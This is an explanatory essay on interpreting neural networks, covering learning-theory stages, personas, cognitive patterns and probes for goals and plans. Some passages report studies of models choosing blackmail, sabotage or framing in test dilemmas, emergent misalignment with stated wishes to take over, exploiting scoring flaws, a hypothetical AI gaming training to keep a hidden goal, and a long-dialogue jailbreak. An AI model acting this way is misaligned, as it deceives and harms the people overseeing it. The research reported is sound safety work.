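| Examples seen | Free energy of the simple solution | Free energy of the accurate solution | More probable |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 134.5 | 228.2 | Simple |
| 14,400 | 1,487.9 | 1,487.5 | About equal |
| 100,000 | 10,057.6 | 9,230.3 | Accurate |

The two solutions are equally probable when n ÷ log n equals the difference in λ divided by the difference in loss. Here that ratio is 15 ÷ 0.01 = 1,500, so n is about 14,400. The switch is abrupt because the ratio of the probabilities depends exponentially on the difference in free energy. By this formula, the simple solution is about 25 times as probable as the accurate one at 14,000 examples, but at 15,000 the accurate one is about 300 times as probable as the simple one.

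Ordinary training keeps one setting of the weights and adjusts it a little at a time, so it isn't Bayesian. In *You Are What You Eat*, Pepin Lehalleur, Hoogland and colleagues (2025) note that the setting it finds may not be one that Bayesian inference would favor. Applying the theory to ordinary training is therefore an assumption, though experiments can test its predictions.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, tested it on a language model with about 3 million weights. They estimated λ at many checkpoints and divided training into stages at the points where λ briefly leveled off. Then they looked for changes in the model's behavior and structure during each stage.

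| Training steps | Main change they found |
|---|---|
| 0 to 900 | The model predicts the next token from the current one alone |
| 900 to 6,500 | It starts to use the positions of tokens and completes common short phrases |
| 6,500 to 8,500 | Attention heads that look at the previous token take shape |
| 8,500 to 17,000 | Heads that find and continue repeated text take shape |
| After 17,000 | No significant change |

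The kind of circuit that continues "Durs" with "ley" forms during the third and fourth stages. Some of its heads had begun to connect during the second stage, but behavioral tests alone would have missed this because the circuit did not yet have a measurable effect on the model's output.

λ correlates with these changes, but Hoogland and colleagues leave the search for a causal connection to later work. λ also fell during the third stage, whereas in the standard theory it rises at transitions. They suggest that the fall may be related to interactions between attention heads, but have no full explanation.

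### From the corner to the cheese

In *Stagewise Reinforcement Learning and the Geometry of the Regret Landscape*, Elliott, Urdshals and colleagues (2026) extended the theory to agents that learn from rewards. They replaced the loss with regret, which is the best achievable reward minus the reward the agent earns. They then trained an agent, represented as a mouse, to find cheese on an 11 by 11 grid. The cheese was in the top left corner in a large minority of episodes and could be anywhere in the others.

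The researchers trained 25 agents from different random starting points. In a typical run, the agent spent a long time in each of three stages and moved quickly from one to the next.

| Stage | What the agent does | Average λ |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Moves up or left at random, wherever the cheese is | 28 |
| 2 | Heads for the top left, passing through the cheese if it is on the way | 126 |
| 3 | Goes straight to the cheese | 329 |

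As the theory predicts, regret fell and λ rose at each transition. λ varied considerably between agents in the later stages, but the averages were far apart. During the third stage, λ fell gradually while the agent's behavior hardly changed. Elliott and colleagues attribute this to the network developing simpler representations of the same policy.

The second stage is a real instance of the corner problem from the grid network. If the researchers had stopped training there, their agent would have gone to the corner, although they rewarded it only for finding cheese. The early agent had a different destination from the later one, so it was not just a rougher copy, as people often assume when they think of training as gradual refinement. Elliott and colleagues suggest that a simpler policy with the wrong goal can keep a better one from developing until the agent has seen enough data.

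λ doesn't reveal what the destination is. An agent trained on a mirror image of this task, with the bottom right corner favored, should have much the same values. Elliott and colleagues identified the stages by comparing the agent's moves with policies they had described in advance, which is easy on a grid with 14,520 possible states and impossible for a language model.

It is also unclear how well such measurements locate a change within a network. Ji, Wang and Sun (2026), in *Bridging Singular Learning Theory and Mechanistic Interpretability at the Billion-Parameter Scale*, studied this in a Pythia model with a billion weights and 154 saved checkpoints, using the task of closing nested brackets in the right order. They used interventions to find a circuit of 26 components among the model's 144 attention heads and blocks of neurons. Then they measured how steeply the error rises as each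 component's weights are disturbed, a quantity closely related to λ.

Changes in this steepness between checkpoints correlated with changes in the effect of removing the component, with a median correlation of 0.51. But when Ji and colleagues compared each component's steepness with the typical removal effect across the whole model, the correlation was still 0.50, so most of the agreement came from a trend that the components shared. At the last checkpoint, ranking the components by estimated λ gave roughly the same order as ranking them by the effect of removal, with a correlation of 0.64. The correlation fell to 0.16 for brackets in natural text, where the researchers hadn't identified a circuit. On this evidence, the method is better at detecting when a model is changing than at identifying which part is responsible.

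### What history adds when the weights are known

The main argument against treating history as a level is that it makes no difference to prediction once we have the weights. If we know every weight and the exact input, we can calculate the output. Learning how training produced those weights won't change the result:

P(output | weights, input, history) = P(output | weights, input)

Philosophers say that the weights "screen off" the history from the output. This also holds for language models that choose tokens at random, because the weights and the input fix the probability of each token. A grid network whose weights we set by hand takes the same steps as one that reached them through training.

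This argument doesn't rule out every intermediate level. Circuits and features don't improve the predictions of someone who can run the whole network either, but researchers work out circuits from the weights and activations, so a circuit is a shorter description of the same network. They can't work out the training history in the same way, because many different histories could end in the same weights. Training history describes the process that produced the network, so it isn't a level between the network's arithmetic and the agent it appears to be.

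Researchers can calculate the learning coefficient, λ, from a single checkpoint and the data, without knowing how training reached that point. λ therefore describes a network together with the task its loss is measured on. Developmental interpretability compares these descriptions across checkpoints.

Training history can still be good evidence about a network, even when we have its weights. Anyone with a copy of a model can see what it does with a given prompt, but nobody can try every prompt, and nobody can yet read from the weights what the model would do with the rest. McCoy and colleagues relied on knowing what GPT-4 was trained to do when they predicted that it would be worse at counting 29 letters than 30.

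Records of training are especially helpful when two goals fit the same behavior. Pepin Lehalleur and colleagues emphasize that equal performance in training doesn't guarantee the same behavior elsewhere. If we see the mouse find cheese only in the top left corner, we can't tell whether it is heading for the cheese or for the corner. The training record shows whether the cheese was ever anywhere else, which helps us decide what to test. If the cheese was always in the corner, training never rewarded the agent for choosing the cheese over the corner, and other researchers found that such an agent keeps going to the corner when the cheese is elsewhere. If the cheese moved often, an agent that ignored it would have lost reward, though it might still ignore it if training stopped early.

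On some theories, history also determines what an internal state represents. Dretske held, roughly, that a state represents whatever it indicated when learning gave it control over behavior. Two robots could have identical weights, including a neuron that responds to round yellow things and makes the robot pick them up. Suppose the first robot learned this in a room full of lemons and the second in a room full of tennis balls. If both now pick up a tennis ball, Dretske's theory implies that the first has mistaken it for a lemon and the second has made no mistake.

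Oddly, the theory implies that if someone typed in weights at random and happened to produce the same network, the neuron would represent nothing, even though the robot would behave in exactly the same way. A network's history may determine whether we should say that a robot wants lemons, but this dispute matters less than it may seem for finding goal-relevant structure. We defined that structure by its effect on outcomes, and the neuron has the same effect on what each of the three robots picks up.

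### Which training carries over

If training records are useful evidence, two models that do equally well on a test should sometimes differ elsewhere in ways that follow from how they were trained. Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) report such a case in *Teaching Claude Why*. They tested Claude models on fictional dilemmas in which an AI assistant could achieve its goal through blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They then gave Claude Sonnet 4 different kinds of further training and measured how often it misbehaved.

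| Further training | Amount of text | Rate of misbehavior |
|---|---|---|
| None | None | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the assistant does nothing wrong | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas in which it also reasons about its values | About 30 million tokens | About 3% |
| More of the same | About 85 million tokens | About 1% |
| Conversations advising people about their own ethical dilemmas | 3 million tokens | About 1% |

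In the advice conversations, a person faced the dilemma and the model only discussed it, whereas in the tests the model itself faced the dilemma and could act by using tools. The advice therefore resembled the tests much less than the other training data did, but training on it worked as well as training on about 28 times as much text about similar dilemmas.

A broader automated audit by Kutasov and colleagues revealed the difference. Training on dilemmas similar to the test had lowered the test score without reducing misbehavior on the audit's separate measures. The model trained on advice did best on the audit's overall measure of misbehavior. Someone who saw only the two models' scores on the dilemmas would have judged them about equally safe, but knowing what was in the training data would have given them a reason to distrust the score of the model trained on similar dilemmas.

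Anthropic's released models showed the same pattern. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which had trained on dilemmas like those in the test, almost never blackmailed anyone. But in situations far from its training, it misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which had not trained on such dilemmas. This comparison is weaker evidence because the two models also differ in other ways.

How we describe the training also matters. Every example behind the 15% result showed an assistant refusing to do wrong, so "we trained it to refuse" is accurate, but it omits the detail that made the most difference, which is whether the assistant explained its reasons, as it did in the examples that worked better. When the researchers skipped the final step in preparing the advice conversations, in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why), the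 rate of misbehavior was 19% instead of about 1%.

They also trained models on documents about the constitution and stories about AIs behaving well. A large set of these reduced the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%, even though the stories weren't written to address blackmail. The benefit lasted through later training with rewards.

Kutasov and colleagues call several of these results surprising and don't fully understand why the methods work. Before these experiments, knowing how a model was trained would not have been enough to predict its behavior. The methods may not work as well on more capable models. The study measured only behavior, so its results don't establish what changed inside the models.

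Their explanation is that where safety training has gaps, a model falls back on what it learned from ordinary text and treats the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story about an AI. In one of their tests, the model misbehaved more often when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. If they are right, the advice and the stories worked by changing the character the model takes on. The training record would then be indirect evidence about that character, and researchers could also look for it in the trained network.

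## Do personas, traits and cognitive patterns form a level just below the agent?

Kutasov and colleagues were explaining a network from the agent down when they suggested that their training had changed the character a model takes on. Explanations based on features and circuits build up from the arithmetic. The candidate levels closest to the agent are personas, single traits such as a tendency to flatter, and "cognitive patterns", which are computations that influence what a model does.

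### The network and the character

Marks, Lindsey and Olah give the fullest account of personas in *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), and credit the basic idea to earlier writers. A language model first learns to predict text, much of it by or about people. In one example, Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that David secretly wants. To continue the story well, the model has to track what each of them knows and wants. By learning to predict such text, it learns to simulate a great many characters. Developers then train it further on conversations between a user and an "Assistant". Marks and colleagues think this mostly refines one of the many characters the model can already simulate.

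On this account, the language model is a network that continues text, and the Assistant is a character in that text. Marks and colleagues are wary of attributing beliefs and goals to the network, but they think it makes sense to attribute them to the Assistant, as we do to David.

The intentional stance explains a chatbot's behavior by beliefs and goals. The persona account adds that the network draws these from characters in text. The two accounts make different predictions because the intentional stance assumes rationality, while characters in text are often irrational. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro sometimes expressed panic while playing Pokémon, and its reasoning seemed to get worse when it did. A Claude model running a vending machine business told a customer it would deliver the goods in person, wearing a blazer and tie. Neither behavior served any goal the developers were training for, but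 both make sense if the network draws on human characters.

It also draws on fictional machines. When researchers began Claude Opus 4's private reasoning with words about not revealing a secret goal, the model continued that the goal was making paperclips. Making paperclips is a stock example in stories about AI takeover, and Marks and colleagues find it extremely implausible that anything in the later training encouraged this response.

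### What an answer implies about who gave it

The persona account is most useful for predicting the effects of training. Marks and colleagues ask what sort of character would give a particular answer to a prompt, and expect training on that answer to make the Assistant more like that character.

This would explain a result known as emergent misalignment. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues found that models trained to write insecure code also expressed a desire to harm people or take over the world. The intentional stance gives no reason to expect this, since an agent that wants to write insecure code needn't want to do other harm. But a person who slips security holes into someone's code is more likely than most to be malicious. Similarly, a model trained to use archaic names for birds also said that the United States has 38 states, as if it were the nineteenth century.

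In its strictest form, the idea is that training updates the probability of each character by Bayes' rule:

new probability of a character ∝ old probability × chance that this character would give the answer

Suppose a model starts out 98% confident that the Assistant is competent and well-meaning, and gives 1% each to a malicious Assistant and a careless one. Suppose also that, when asked for ordinary code, the three would write insecure code 1%, 50% and 30% of the time. With these invented numbers, a single example of insecure code would lower the model's confidence in the competent, well-meaning Assistant from 98% to about 55%.

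| Character | Before training | After one insecure answer | After two | After two, if the user asked for insecure code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competent and well-meaning | 98% | 55% | 3% | 98% |
| Malicious | 1% | 28% | 71% | 1% |
| Careless | 1% | 17% | 26% | 1% |

The last column assumes that all three characters would be equally willing to supply insecure code on request, so the answer is no evidence of which one gave it. Researchers have used this in a technique called inoculation prompting. When they trained models on the same insecure code but changed the prompts to ask for it, the models didn't become broadly misaligned. Marks and colleagues compare this to praising a child for playing a bully in a school play, which teaches acting rather than bullying.

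Statements about a character, like examples of its behavior, can teach a model to act as that character. In a 2023 experiment, researchers trained a model on many versions of the sentence "The AI Assistant Pangolin responds in German". When they told the model to respond as Pangolin, it answered in German, although the training had included no examples of Pangolin answering in German.

Evidence against the persona account is harder to identify. Claude Haiku 4.5, asked whether 3 + 5 = 8, confirmed the sum in its private reasoning, told the user it was incorrect, and then apologized and said it was correct. People don't usually behave like this. Marks and colleagues suggest that the network was trying to play a character about whom it had contradictory beliefs. They attribute other strange errors to limits on the network's ability to portray the character, just as a novelist who is bad at physics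 will write a physicist who makes mistakes. These explanations may be right, but if any unhumanlike behavior can be attributed to poor portrayal, such behavior can't test the account. The account's predictions about training are a better test because researchers can make them before seeing the result.

### A layer above the character and a layer below

Kulveit (2024), in *A Three-Layer Model of LLM Psychology*, puts the character between two other layers. In the surface layer, certain words trigger near-reflexive responses, such as stock refusals and safety disclaimers. The character layer makes some kinds of response much more probable than others. Kulveit compares it to Gandalf, who near the end of *The Lord of the Rings* is very unlikely to start explaining that magic is superstition and that Gondor should industrialize. The deepest layer, the predictive ground layer, models everything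 in the text, including the user, and has no values of the kind characters have.

This model predicts conflicts between the layers. If someone jokes about violence, the surface layer may produce a stock refusal, but after a longer conversation the character layer may override it. The ground layer can also override the character. For example, some users get a language model to answer harmful questions by first giving it a very long invented dialogue in which an AI assistant answers many such questions. The pattern in the dialogue then outweighs the character's usual reluctance.

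Applying the intentional stance to the whole system would mean describing these shifts as one agent changing its mind. Kulveit's model can instead help someone decide what to change. For example, rewording a request might get past a reflexive refusal but would do little about one that comes from the character. Kulveit also expects a character to show through its roles, so Claude playing Socrates would still be recognizably Claude.

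Kulveit based the model on long experience with language models, particularly Claude, and calls its first results "retrodictions", meaning explanations of things people had already noticed. Kulveit acknowledges that no tools exist to verify this kind of psychological model, and that describing the layers may lead language models to imitate them.

The layers may not be separate parts of the network, either. Training a character might only change what the ground layer predicts the Assistant will say, in which case the character would be one of the things the ground layer predicts. A year later, Kulveit wrote that characters were deeper than ordinary roles, and that the default one could steer the computation beneath it. If so, researchers should be able to find something in the network specific to the default character.

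### Could a goal belong to no character?

If the Assistant accounts for everything an AI system does, we can learn the system's goals just by learning the Assistant's. Marks and colleagues aren't sure the Assistant accounts for everything, and they describe several possibilities.

At one extreme is the view that the network has alien goals of its own and plays the Assistant only when that serves those goals. People often draw this network as a shoggoth, a tentacled monster from horror fiction, wearing a friendly mask. At the other extreme is the view that the network is like an operating system that runs characters, and only the characters have goals. In between is the view that a simple mechanism, called a router, chooses which character to play.

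A system could have a goal that none of its characters has if it contains a router, a mechanism that chooses which character to play. Marks and colleagues imagine a network that can play Alice, who knows about events up to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge ends in 2020. Developers train the system to answer questions knowledgeably but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The network might learn to play an Alice who lies, or it might learn to switch to Bob whenever the Olympics come up. In the second case no character is lying, because Bob doesn't know the answer, but the system still hides information it has.

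The switch from Alice to Bob is goal-relevant structure because it determines whether the user gets the information. A personality test would not reveal the switch, and neither would a complete account of what Alice and Bob believe, just as studying the coin collector's walking network revealed nothing about coins.

An experiment on Claude Sonnet 4.5 suggests that the Assistant's preferences can at least affect text outside its own turns. Marks and colleagues wrote a message in which a user promises to flip a coin to choose the model's task. Heads would mean a simple probability question, which the model likes, and tails would mean helping to poison a city's water supply. They cut the message off just before the result and had the model continue it. It wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. The effect held across 50 versions of the message, which used five liked and five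 disliked tasks and swapped heads with tails. Before its Assistant training, the model typically gave each result a probability of about 50%.

The model was completing the user's words, so a network that merely predicted what each person would say should have stayed near 50%. This result counts against the strictest operating-system view, and against treating training as only Bayesian updating about the Assistant. But it doesn't establish that the network has its own goals. The Assistant's traits may carry over to other characters, or the network may have learned to predict stories in which events turn out as the Assistant would prefer. Marks and colleagues also point out that trained models mostly continue ordinary text as untrained ones do. When a request for a poem about cats lacked the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were part of a computer file.

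More training could change this. Networks trained from scratch to play chess and Go become very good at pursuing a goal without any human characters to draw on. Marks and colleagues expect that much longer training with rewards would give language models more opportunity to develop goals outside a persona. However, they did not find the persona account less useful during 2025, when such training grew considerably.

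### Patterns that gain and lose influence

*Thinking About LLMs in Terms of Cognitive Patterns* (Betley, 2026) proposes a vocabulary that doesn't depend on characters. Betley argues that good science often needs suitable concepts, that the current ones for language models are probably holding back alignment research, and that concepts more useful for understanding, predicting and aligning models might correspond more closely to how training changes a model.

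Betley takes the term "cognitive pattern" from the behavioral selection model, a theory of how AI systems acquire motivations. A cognitive pattern is a computation inside an AI that influences its actions, and particular contexts can activate it. The standard example is a robot with a pattern that makes it grab any trash it sees near the center of its view. Suppose the robot earns a reward for putting trash in a bin. The theory then works as follows:

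1. The robot sees a can, and the pattern becomes active.
2. The pattern makes the robot more likely to grab the can.
3. The robot bins the can and earns a reward.
4. Training strengthens the parts of the network that made the action more likely, including the pattern.

If the pattern also makes the robot throw away its owner's keys, and the robot is penalized for this, training will weaken the pattern or narrow the contexts that activate it. A pattern that is never active during training is never rewarded or penalized, so training doesn't directly select for or against it.

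We can measure a pattern's influence by removing it and seeing how much the probabilities of the robot's actions change:

influence = sum over actions of p′ × ln(p′ ÷ p)

Here p is an action's normal probability and p′ is its probability with the pattern removed. This is the same KL divergence that Shilov and colleagues used for groups of neurons. Suppose the robot grabs a can half the time without the pattern. If the pattern raises this to 60% early in training and 90% later, its influence grows from 0.02 to 0.51. In a room with no trash, its influence is zero throughout training.

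The theory calls a pattern a motivation if it favors actions that it expects to lead to some result. For an AI trained to write code, with rewards for passing tests and for pleasing an automatic judge, at least three sorts of motivation could earn the highest reward:

- It might want the reward itself, or something closely tied to it.
- It might want something else in the long run, such as paperclips, and do well in training so that developers will deploy it with that goal intact.
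- It might have a collection of narrower drives, such as passing tests in one context and pleasing the judge in another.

All three look the same in training but could behave very differently afterwards, like the agents that went to the cheese or to the corner. Selection by reward can't distinguish them, so the theory also has to account for which motivations a network is likely to form. One general motivation may be simpler to represent than many narrow ones, but narrow drives may be quicker to act on. The motivation the developers want may not be among the three, because if some of the tests are wrong, an AI that follows the developers' intentions will get less reward than one that passes every test.

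The idea of selection still helps explain models that behave differently in different contexts. Anthropic researchers studied a model that exploited flaws in its scoring when it wrote code but behaved well in ordinary conversation. It is easier to describe this model as having two patterns with different triggers than as a single character whose changes need explaining.

That flexibility is also the vocabulary's main weakness. For any AI, we could posit a separate motivation for each context to take whatever action the AI takes there. This list would fit the AI's behavior perfectly but predict nothing new, like the lookup table for the grid network. The theory's defenders see it as an advantage that the same terms can describe both goal-directed and other behavior. But a list of patterns needs a constraint to keep it short, such as requiring each pattern to explain behavior in contexts that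 weren't used to identify it.

The theory defines a cognitive pattern as a computation inside the AI but uses "motivation" to summarize behavior, without assuming that any part of the network resembles a motivation or a belief. Evidence that an AI acts as though it wanted reward is therefore not enough to identify a cognitive pattern inside it.

The order of events in training can matter too. An AI that is penalized for a few clumsy attempts at cheating may never try a subtler version that would have been rewarded. Its final patterns would then depend on accidents early in training, and predicting that it will have the patterns that earn the most reward would be wrong.

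### Finding a trait in the activations

Researchers have looked inside language models for traits, and these are the easiest of the three candidates to locate. Chen and colleagues (2025) represented a trait such as "evil" or "sycophancy" by a direction called a persona vector. To compute one, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, record the model's activations for both, and subtract one average from the other:

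persona vector = average activations with the trait − average activations without it

For example, if two neurons average 3 and 1 during malicious responses and 1 and 2 during ordinary ones, the vector is the difference, (2, −1). Adding it to the activations should make the model more malicious, and subtracting it should make the model less so. Researchers can also measure how far a prompt or further training has moved a model in that direction.

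Marks and colleagues report that persona vectors caused the behavior they were named for. Instructions, examples in the prompt, and training data could all move a model along the same vector. This supports the persona account because it suggests that training can shift the Assistant's character in the same way as a prompt that asks the model to play someone else.

Wang and colleagues (2025) looked for the cause of emergent misalignment in GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. They used a sparse autoencoder to find features that became more active after the harmful training. Strengthening or weakening one of these, the "toxic persona" feature, had the largest effect on whether the model misbehaved. The same feature was active on quotations from morally questionable characters in the model's pretraining data. The narrow training therefore seems to have drawn on a type of character the model had already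 learned, as Marks and colleagues would predict.

Lu and colleagues found a direction that separates the Assistant from other characters. The Assistant lies at one end, near helpful professionals, and pushing a model toward the other end appears to make it stop identifying as an AI assistant. The direction also exists in models before any Assistant training. Emotional conversations could cause a model to drift away from the Assistant end, and it then behaved less like the Assistant.

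Similarly, Sofroniew and colleagues reported in April 2026 that emotion concepts inside Claude Sonnet 4.5 causally affect its behavior.

This evidence may make the persona account look better than it is. Marks and colleagues warn that representations carried over from the original training text may be easier to interpret than those that develop during Assistant training, so researchers would tend to find the ones that fit the account. In one study, fewer than 1% of features were specific to models with Assistant training. But such features often concern refusals, false information, or questions about the model's own emotions, which are important to how the Assistant behaves.

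### Psychological labels on directions

Skeptics can object that "evil" and "desperation" are everyday words for human psychology that researchers have attached to directions in a network. Han, Kocielnik and colleagues (2025) similarly complain that research on the personalities of language models had relied mainly on simplified self-report questionnaires and had done little to check the answers against behavior. A model that describes itself as agreeable may only be repeating what agreeable people write on questionnaires.

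Steering experiments answer that complaint well because they measure what a model does, but they answer the objection about labels less completely. The vector is a difference between averages, so it will include anything else that separates the two sets of responses. If the malicious responses were also ruder or more theatrical, adding the vector could make a model sound like a villain without giving it any wish to do harm. To distinguish a villainous manner from malice, researchers would need a case in which the two predict different actions, such as a task where a malicious agent could do damage quietly. Labels can also mislead, since only one of Anthropic's several desperation features led Claude Haiku 4.5 to blackmail.

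Stronger evidence comes from descriptions that carry over to new situations. Wang and colleagues' feature connects three things that could have turned out to be unrelated: training on a narrow task, misbehavior outside that task, and the speech of unpleasant characters in ordinary text. If the feature's label had been chosen just to suit the narrow training, there would be no particular reason to expect it to fit the characters' speech too.

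Traits therefore do fairly well on the prediction test and the intervention test. One direction summarizes behavior over many prompts, and changing it has effects that its name suggests. Traits do less well on the detail test. Chen and colleagues found that the "evil" vector breaks down into finer features, including psychological manipulation, insults and conspiracy theories. Two models could be equally far along the vector, one because it insults people and the other because it manipulates them. Their positions on the vector would not show this difference, which matters for judging which of them might deceive its developers.

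A whole persona is harder to test because nobody can yet swap one for another as cleanly as researchers swapped Texas for California. The best evidence that a persona works as a unit is that changing one of its habits changes others, as happened when researchers trained models to write insecure code. If traits varied independently, that training should have affected only the code.

### Is the persona a level, or the agent itself?

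In *Three Levels for Large Language Model Cognition*, Angelou (2025) argues that where to divide Marr's levels in a language model tends to be a choice that needs justification. Personas, traits and cognitive patterns need different justifications because they are different kinds of thing.

When we take the intentional stance toward a chatbot, we are mostly describing its persona. If we predict that Claude will decline a request because it dislikes causing harm, we are treating the Assistant as an agent, and calling that agent a persona doesn't add a lower level of description. The persona account does add a claim about design, that the network works by continuing the behavior of characters it has learned from text. This claim explains, from the design stance, why the intentional stance works so well on chatbots and when it will fail. It predicts the panic and the side effects of insecure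 code, neither of which follows from the Assistant's beliefs and desires.

Traits, when researchers locate them, are features, meaning units that carry some content the network uses. Having a name from psychology doesn't make a trait larger than other features. For example, a direction for sarcasm and a direction for Texas can both lie in the residual stream of the same layer.

Cognitive patterns don't have a fixed size either. The trash-grabbing reflex could be a small circuit, and a long-term plan could involve most of the network. Cognitive patterns all influence action and can be selected by training, so the term concerns both causes and history. It is close to goal-relevant structure but broader. For example, whatever sets the order of the grid agent's steps is a cognitive pattern because it influences what the agent does, but someone who wants to know where the agent is heading can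 ignore it.

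## What have studies that looked for goals inside networks found?

A designer of chess programs once criticized a rival program to Dennett by saying, "It thinks it should get its queen out early." The remark was useful because an opponent could usually count on chasing that queen around the board. But in *A Cure for the Common Code* (1978), Dennett pointed out that none of the program's many explicit representations meant "get the queen out early", and that the habit came from how they worked together.

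For example, suppose a chess program gives a position one point for every square its pieces can move to, and picks the move that leads to the highest score. In the middle of an empty board, a queen can reach 27 squares, a rook 14, a bishop 13 and a knight 8, so the program will tend to bring its queen out early. The scoring rule is goal-relevant structure, because leaving the queen's moves out of the count would keep the queen on its starting square for longer. But the rule doesn't mention queens, and someone could understand every line of the program without finding a part that represents the aim of bringing the queen out early.

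In *Propositional Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher David Chalmers (2025) sets researchers the more demanding task of building systems that log an AI's most relevant propositional attitudes over time, which he calls thought logging. A propositional attitude combines a proposition, such as "it is hot outside", with an attitude toward it, such as believing it or wanting it. Currently active attitudes would be in the network's activations, and lasting ones in its weights.

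On Chalmers's view, a list of active features isn't enough to tell what a system believes or has as a goal. Features for killing and for humans could both be active whether the system represents "kill humans" or "don't kill humans". Knowing the whole proposition isn't enough either, because a system that represents a war might believe that one has started or have one as its goal. Chalmers doesn't require the system to have a mind, so a thermostat can have the goal of keeping a room at 70 degrees. A belief can also take the form of a map instead of a sentence.

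The grid network shows why attitudes such as wanting are hard to read. Its input gives the target's column as 6, but that number doesn't indicate whether the agent wants to go there. If we reversed the sign of every weight, the agent would walk away from the same square. The square is a target because of how the weights connect its position to the agent's steps.

Chalmers traces the task to a problem that the philosopher David Lewis posed in 1974. Lewis asked how we could work out what a man called Karl believes, wants and means, given all the facts about him as a physical system. Donald Davidson had posed a similar problem a year earlier, but allowed only facts about behavior. Researchers with a copy of a network face Lewis's version of the problem, since they can read every weight and activation.

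The two views lead to different ways of searching for goals. Someone guided by the queen example would start with a reliable pattern in behavior and look for whatever sustains it, which may be spread over parts that have other functions. On this view, failing to find a unit for the goal would not be evidence that the system lacks it. Someone building Chalmers's log would look for contents inside the network, and then for the role that makes each one a belief or a desire. A log of only what the chess program explicitly represents would omit its tendency to bring its queen out early.

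### A target that researchers could move

In an early search, Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023) found what looked like a goal at a particular location inside a network. Their paper, *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, studied a network that steers a mouse through pictures of mazes. During training, the cheese was always in or near the top right corner. When the cheese was elsewhere, the mouse sometimes went to it and sometimes went to the corner, depending on the maze. The researchers concluded that the network had several context-dependent goals.

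The network processes each picture with filters, each of which produces a channel, a grid of activations laid out like a rough map of the maze. Mini and colleagues found eleven channels that tracked the location of the cheese. They could often steer the mouse toward a place they had chosen by changing these channels by hand or by combining activations from runs on different mazes. Their control was incomplete, in part because the network stored the cheese's location in more than one place.

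This result passes the intervention test better than most findings about goals. It also fits Marr's algorithmic level well, since the channels represent a position and later layers use it to choose a step. But the researchers identified circuits for only one of the network's goals. The tendency to head for the corner may be more like the early queen, with no separate representation of the corner that researchers could change.

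The edit moved the mouse, but its effect is also ambiguous from the intentional stance. The mouse may still have wanted cheese and now had a false belief about where it was, or the researchers may have given it a new destination.

### Plans in a puzzle game

In the game Sokoban, the player pushes boxes onto marked squares but can't pull them, so one wrong push can make a level impossible to finish. In *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning*, Bush, Chung and colleagues (2025) studied a network that had learned the game from rewards alone, without being given the rules or a search procedure, though its architecture let it process its activations several times before each move.

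The researchers trained linear probes to read, for every square, the direction from which the agent would next step onto it and the direction in which the agent would next push a box off it. The probes could also output "never". Their outputs formed a map of arrows showing the route the agent was going to take. The arrows became more accurate when the agent had extra time before its first move. They seemed to spread forward from the boxes and backward from the marked squares at once, much as in bidirectional search.

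To test whether the agent used these plans, Bush and colleagues built levels with a short route and a long one. They added the probes' directions to the activations so that the arrows followed the long route, and the agent usually took it.

This almost completely answers Marr's algorithmic question, because it identifies both the representation (the arrows) and the algorithm (the two-way search). The intentional-stance description, "it plans ahead", is also correct but leaves out how the plan forms.

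Finding a plan is different from finding a goal. Changing the arrows affected the route more than the outcome, because the long route led to the same boxes. Multiplying "left" and "right" by ten had a similar effect in the grid network. The goal of getting boxes onto marked squares shows in where the plans start, but the researchers didn't locate a separate part that makes those squares the goal.

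### A language model with a blurry map

The maze and Sokoban networks each learned one game. In *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for similar structure in GPT-OSS-20B, a general language model whose weights OpenAI has released. They gave it a text version of a grid with walls and asked it to move to a goal square one step at a time. The grids ranged from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and the main behavioral tests covered 3,000 trips.

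About 97% of the model's moves followed a shortest route on the smallest grids, compared with about 79% on the largest. Rotating or reflecting a grid, or swapping the start with the goal, made no significant difference. When a locked door blocked the way, the model fetched the key first and always reached the goal.

When the researchers removed the door, which made the key useless, the model still picked up the key on 17% of trips, and 75% of its mistaken moves were toward the key. In a maze with two equally short routes, one of which contained a useless key, it collected the key 67% of the time. The prompt gave it no reason to collect these keys. Arghal and colleagues suggest that the model may have learned from text about games that keys mean progress. Saying that the model "likes keys" therefore helps predict its moves, much like the remark about the queen, but the study didn't trace the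 habit to any part of the network.

The researchers looked inside the model for beliefs about the grid. They took activations from the end of the prompt, just before the model began to reason, and trained probes to identify what each square contained. On 11 by 11 grids, a linear probe correctly identified about 39% of the squares. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,024 neurons correctly identified about 76%, which suggests that the network doesn't store the map in a simple linear form.

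Even the better probe recovered only a blurry map. It was poor at finding walls and tended to label several neighboring squares as the agent or the goal. But its best prediction for the position of each was, on average, less than two squares off, even on the largest grids.

Arghal and colleagues then checked whether the model's wrong moves were right for its own map of the grid. They worked out the best move on each decoded map and compared it with the model's actual move. On average across grid sizes, the model's move suited the decoded map 82.5% of the time. Of the moves that were wrong on the real grid, 57.9% were right on the decoded map. The researchers conclude that many failures came from poor information about the grid rather than a lack of direction toward the goal.

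That conclusion is plausible, but the numbers support it less strongly than they seem to. On an open grid, two of the four possible moves usually bring the agent closer to the goal, so even a random move will often look correct on a mistaken map. The researchers also trained the probe to predict the real grid, so when it gets a square wrong, it may have misread a true belief rather than detected a false one.

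The map that the probes recovered was about 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards. A second kind of probe, used to predict the model's next ten moves, became better at predicting the first move after reasoning but worse at predicting long sequences.

| What the best plan probe read correctly | Before reasoning | After reasoning | Random guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The next move | 41.5% | 66.5% | 25% |
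| All of the next five moves | 7.3% | Lower than before reasoning | 0.1% |

The activations just before the model acts therefore seem to hold less information about the grid and more about the next step. The model still had access to the grid in its prompt, so the map may have become less necessary at that point without being lost.

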